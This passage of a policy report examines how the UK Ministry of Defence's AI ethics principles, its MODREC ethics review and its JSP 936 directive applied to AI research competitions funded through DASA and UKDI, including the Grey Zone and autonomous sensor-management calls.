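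These witnesses sell to the MOD and want it to spend more with firms like theirs. Booth's latest figures, for 2024-25, also predate UKDI. His complaint about the MOD's new small-business office is more current. He said the office had four staff and could not award contracts, although the MOD aimed to raise its spending with small firms by £2.5 billion by May 2028.

CSIS points out that an AI model can become less accurate after purchase as conditions change or adversaries adapt, so the MOD needs contracts that cover monitoring and updates. The MOD's standard intellectual property terms do not properly cover training data or model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. CSIS also found that many procurement staff lacked the skills to judge AI, and that the Arena had no permanent status and no published plan that suppliers could prepare for.

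Money for the stage after a prototype is still the main weakness. UKDI has £1.6 billion through 2030, which could pay for larger trials than DASA could afford, but the armed forces must still fit buying and maintaining what works into their own plans. The Ministry of Defence's leaders promised a "clear pipeline" for moving successful local experiments into wide use in their June 2026 letter to staff, four years after the AI strategy promised adoption "at pace and scale". The swarm competition may be an early test of that pipeline, but the MOD's tender notice offered successful suppliers continued joint development, with no commitment to buy any quantity of the finished software.

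## How far the ethical principles shaped DASA's competitions

DASA funded AI at an early stage, often before it had a military user. The MOD's five ethical principles still applied to this work, because the MOD wrote them to cover a system's whole life and every use "from battlespace to back office". DASA gave them only a line or two in the rules of its 2023 competitions. It did not mention them in a competition on autonomous sensors it launched in December 2025.

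### What the principles mean for a supplier

The principles are in an annex to the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The MOD spent more than 18 months consulting over 100 experts on them, in partnership with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body. Because the principles are broad, the last column of this table applies them to an imagined tool that would help analysts work out who was behind a false story spreading online, the kind of tool DASA sought in the Grey Zone competition.

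| Principle | What the MOD requires | What the tool's supplier might have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Assess the good and bad effects on people, including civilians and military targets | Consider the people whose posts the tool analyses and anyone it wrongly blames |
| Responsibility | Establish who answers for the system's results and how people control it | Specify which decisions belong to the analyst and who answers for faults in the model |
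| Understanding | Design the system so that the relevant people can understand it and its outputs | Show the analyst the evidence behind each attribution |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Look for unintended bias and harm, and reduce them | Check whether the tool wrongly flags some languages or communities more than others |
| Reliability | Demonstrate that the system is reliable, robust and secure | Test the tool on new material and against people trying to fool it |

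The MOD left a lot of room for judgement in its ethical principles. It gave priority to human life and wellbeing "while taking account of military necessity". It also accepted that nobody can fully explain some machine learning systems, and asked for the ability to audit either the system or its outputs. A supplier could therefore satisfy the principle of understanding with a fairly opaque model, provided the MOD could check its results well enough.

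In the AI strategy, the MOD also listed what it expected from "responsible AI suppliers", including disclosing a system's limitations. This is more practical than the principles, and perhaps harder for a small firm trying to win its first defence contract. But it was only an expectation, and a DASA applicant's binding obligations came from the competition rules and the contract.

### Ideas on the drawing board

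The MOD did not want the principles to discourage ambitious ideas, and in the policy statement it decided against "filtering out ideas or concepts when they are still on the drawing board". It compared AI to electricity, saying that the planners of a major system would start with what they wanted it to achieve and deal with electrical safety during design, manufacture and use. It thought limits imposed at the start would tend to be arbitrary and would soon be out of date.

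This makes some sense for DASA's work. A six-month project can rarely show how a finished product will behave, and the same image-recognition method might help a rescue team or guide a missile. But electrical engineers have established safety standards, whereas the MOD was still developing its rules for AI. Some early choices are also hard to reverse. If a firm trains a model on data it had no right to use, a reviewer may have to tell it to start again several years later.

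The MOD ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It must also review new weapons for compliance with international law, starting when it studies or develops them. It promised its teams frameworks for identifying safety, legal and ethical risks early. An early-stage funder like DASA therefore had good reason to ask about risks and to reject plainly unlawful ideas, but not to reject an idea just because its eventual use was uncertain.

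This approach depends on the later checks working. CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), published the day the strategy launched, said that principles and policy were not enough to ensure ethical outcomes and that the MOD would have to implement them across the whole organisation.

### The Grey Zone rules

In the Grey Zone competition document, DASA invited proposals that "consider" the MOD's position on AI ethics. To pass the matching pass/fail item, bidders only had to confirm that they had done so, not explain what they had concluded. Read literally, this requirement allowed a firm to pass even if it had decided that its product fell short of the policy.

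Bidders also had to identify any ethical, legal or regulatory factors, explain how they would manage the risks, and include break points in the project in case approvals did not arrive. DASA would automatically treat a proposal without this information as non-compliant. Firms that planned to use open-source information, such as social media posts, had to say so and follow UK law and MOD policy on it. Bidders did not have to organise their plans for ethical risks around the five principles.

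DASA did not score AI ethics separately from desirability, feasibility and viability. The November 2025 version of its general guidance for assessors lists legal and ethical concerns under viability, as one of four points on project delivery. Assessors check whether the applicant has identified concerns such as MODREC approval, data protection and the law on investigatory powers, and has allowed enough time to deal with them. If DASA gave similar guidance in 2023, a firm could have lost marks for poor planning, but it would probably have gained little for unusually careful work on bias.

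The rules seem limited for work on social media and the attribution of hostile acts. The third challenge, on responses, could include "formulating and planning information activities", so a funded tool might have helped the MOD to influence people as well as monitor them. Mistakes could have affected members of the public who had no connection with an adversary, but DASA asked no specific question about them.

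However, the published rules do not show everything that happened during assessment. Assessors could have raised ethical objections under any of the three headings, and officials could have raised them at the Decision Conference. Even bidders could not see the assessors' recommendations, so outsiders cannot tell whether an ethical objection ever changed a decision.

### Why MODREC is a different check

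A second ethical item on the Grey Zone pass/fail list required bidders to state whether they needed approval from MODREC, the MOD's research ethics committee. The committee's job is to protect people who take part in research, so this was not an ethical review of the AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Governance of Research Involving Human Participants* (2024) identifies the head of the Defence Medical Services as the senior official responsible for the system.

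The Ministry of Defence's *MODREC Guidance for Suppliers* (2022) gives firms three questions for deciding whether to consider a review:

- Does the project involve human participants?
- Is it research?
- Does the MOD fund it, or does it involve MOD staff or participants?

A firm must consider a review only if it answers yes to all three questions. The MOD counts DASA contracts arranged and approved through Dstl as both research and MOD-funded, so most DASA suppliers need to answer only the first question.

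If analysts try out a new attribution tool, for example, the supplier normally needs MODREC approval if it collects data on their stress or behaviour for research, but not if it records only how well the software works. In either case, the committee would not decide whether the MOD should later use the tool, and it would not consider what might happen to someone the tool wrongly identified.

One rule does cover the data used to build an AI system. Suppliers must seek a review if they want to study personal data, such as behavioural records, collected for another purpose without consent for research. This rule might have applied to some Grey Zone projects that used social media. Even then, MODREC would have reviewed the research, not the later military use.

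The timing of ethical approval also gave firms a practical reason to avoid research on human participants, even where it would have been useful. A scientific committee has to approve an application before it reaches MODREC, and the committee cannot do so until the supplier has a contract. A Grey Zone supplier could therefore prepare its paperwork in advance but could not obtain approval before its six months began.

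### The DAIC's stronger wording

DASA used firmer language in the "AI for Defence" topic, which it ran for the Defence AI Centre the same year. It sought proposals that "comply with" the 2022 policy statement, but did not explain how applicants should demonstrate compliance.

Compliance is also hard to define for the early prototypes that the DAIC wanted. A firm can test a prototype for bias, but it cannot establish who in the armed forces will be accountable for the system before they have decided to use it.

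The concerns behind the principles are easier to see in the subjects that DASA listed. Its list of barriers to using AI in defence included the assurance of systems that contain AI, and making AI "robust and resilient". Projects on these subjects would directly help the MOD to meet its reliability principle. The ethics policy may not have been the reason for them, though, since military users want dependable equipment anyway.

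### JSP 936 and early research

JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, set more detailed requirements in November 2024, 17 months after the Grey Zone competition closed. The directive covers early research, since MOD staff must apply the five principles "regardless of the AI technology readiness level".

They must assess a project's ethical risks at the outset, and again if its scope or outputs change enough to affect the risks. The rating depends on the likelihood and impact of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and it determines who has to approve the project:

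- For a minor or moderate risk, the command or other large budget-holder can approve it.
- A major risk goes to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments.
- A severe or critical risk goes to the MOD's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally to ministers.

The MOD also requires special attention to AI used to apply physical force and to novel or contentious uses. If the risks are unacceptable, staff must halt development or deployment until they can manage those risks.

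JSP 936 partly changes the 2022 approach. The MOD still does not want staff to reject difficult ideas. It accepts that some concepts may be impossible to deliver ethically, but considers it "much more likely" that a team could find an acceptable way. However, staff now have to assess the risks themselves at the start, whereas in the Grey Zone competition DASA relied heavily on what bidders told it.

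The directive binds MOD staff, including those who provide or commission research, so it should cover the Dstl teams that sponsor competitions. It does not bind private companies directly, but MOD teams that hire AI suppliers must require them to show that they are competent to deliver a product dependable enough for its intended use. Suppliers must also justify their confidence in any third-party software. The MOD wants the origin of all training and test data documented, along with a check that the data are legal and ethical to use. A DASA contractor would encounter these requirements mainly through its contract and questions from Dstl.

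A small project might not meet many of the requirements in JSP 936, the MOD's AI directive. The MOD wants staff to apply the directive in proportion to the maturity of the AI. It described the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state" and did not want it to handicap essential research. Some of the follow-up guidance would suit small projects. This guidance includes a tool for identifying the people with a stake in a system and a one-page question sheet for each principle, according to *The UK's AI Principles*, part of an online set of AI ethics cards.

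### The sensor management competition

In *Autonomous Sensor Management and Sensor Counter Deception Phase 2* (2025), a competition launched 13 months after JSP 936, DASA and Dstl offered up to £1 million for as many as two projects. They wanted software that could direct a network of sensors and combine their data, even when an enemy was hiding or sending false signals. DASA linked the work to the Digital Targeting Web, a programme of more than £1 billion to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons.

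The projects would finish at TRL 6, with a demonstration in a realistic setting. This work was closer to the use of force than the Grey Zone projects, and on average probably closer to adoption, but DASA mentioned neither the 2022 policy statement nor JSP 936. As in 2023, bidders had to identify ethical, legal and regulatory factors, this time in a risk register, and include break points. DASA also linked to its general guidance on these matters. UKDI kept such a link in a later call, *Biosecurity Frontiers* (2026).

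Bidders for the earlier Grey Zone competition only had to state whether they needed MODREC approval, but bidders for the sensor competition had to confirm that they did not. This let DASA avoid the long wait for a review, but it probably also excluded some useful research, such as a study of how operators' behaviour changes when they rely on automated advice. Such evidence would help the MOD apply its principle of understanding. Suppliers could still run ordinary equipment tests with users.

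Some of the technical rules supported the principles without mentioning ethics. DASA did not want software with restrictions that would make it harder for Dstl to evaluate and assure it. It also required a demonstration with a representative network of sensors. Both rules would make it easier to tell whether the software was reliable.

Dstl may have followed JSP 936 even though DASA did not mention it. Dstl's staff had their own duty to assess the risks of AI projects, and could have done so before the launch without telling bidders. The omission may have mattered more to the bidders. A firm developing a system to this level of maturity would benefit from knowing which tests and records the MOD might later require, because providing them afterwards could be expensive.

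### The MOD's review of its own practice

Under JSP 936, each main part of the Ministry of Defence (MOD) must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees its use of AI and reports on it every year. The MOD summarised the officers' first reports in *Laying the Groundwork*, published in October 2025, and judged that responsible AI practice across defence was at "a formative stage".

The MOD listed 17 organisations with such an officer, including Dstl but not DASA or UKDI. Dstl's officer may have covered DASA's competitions while DASA was part of Dstl. It is less clear who took over when DASA moved to UKDI in July 2025. The MOD also gave no separate findings for Dstl, so the review contains very little about DASA in particular.

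More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. In their statements, all the officers identified a shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge. Organisations also reported that suppliers varied in capability and that contract terms needed to be more consistent. Inconsistent terms are a serious problem for early research by contractors, because JSP 936 applies to them mainly through their contracts.

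The officers expected more AI to pass from research teams to the organisations that would operate it. Some of these organisations were formalising groups so that oversight would continue throughout the transfer. If a DASA project had left ethical problems for later, the transfer would be a natural time to find them.

The MOD concluded from its own officers' statements that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. It did not publish how many projects the officers had assessed, changed or stopped, so readers cannot check this conclusion.

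The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems had been more critical. In December 2023, it concluded that the government had not lived up to its aspiration to be "ambitious, safe, responsible". Among other things, it wanted an official definition of autonomous weapons and a wider role for the MOD's AI Ethics Advisory Panel. In its February 2024 reply, the government declined to adopt a definition. The committee was examining weapons, not research grants, so its criticism applies only indirectly to DASA.

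The panel brings together officials and outside experts in AI, ethics and law, and its role is only advisory. It had met three times by June 2022, when the Ministry of Defence acknowledged in its policy statement that the panel had played no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety.

By October 2025 the panel had met ten times. According to the Ministry of Defence, its work on putting the principles into practice included reviewing draft policy, suggesting good practice from elsewhere and examining real case studies. The ministry did not identify the cases, so it is unclear whether the panel has looked at a project that DASA funded.
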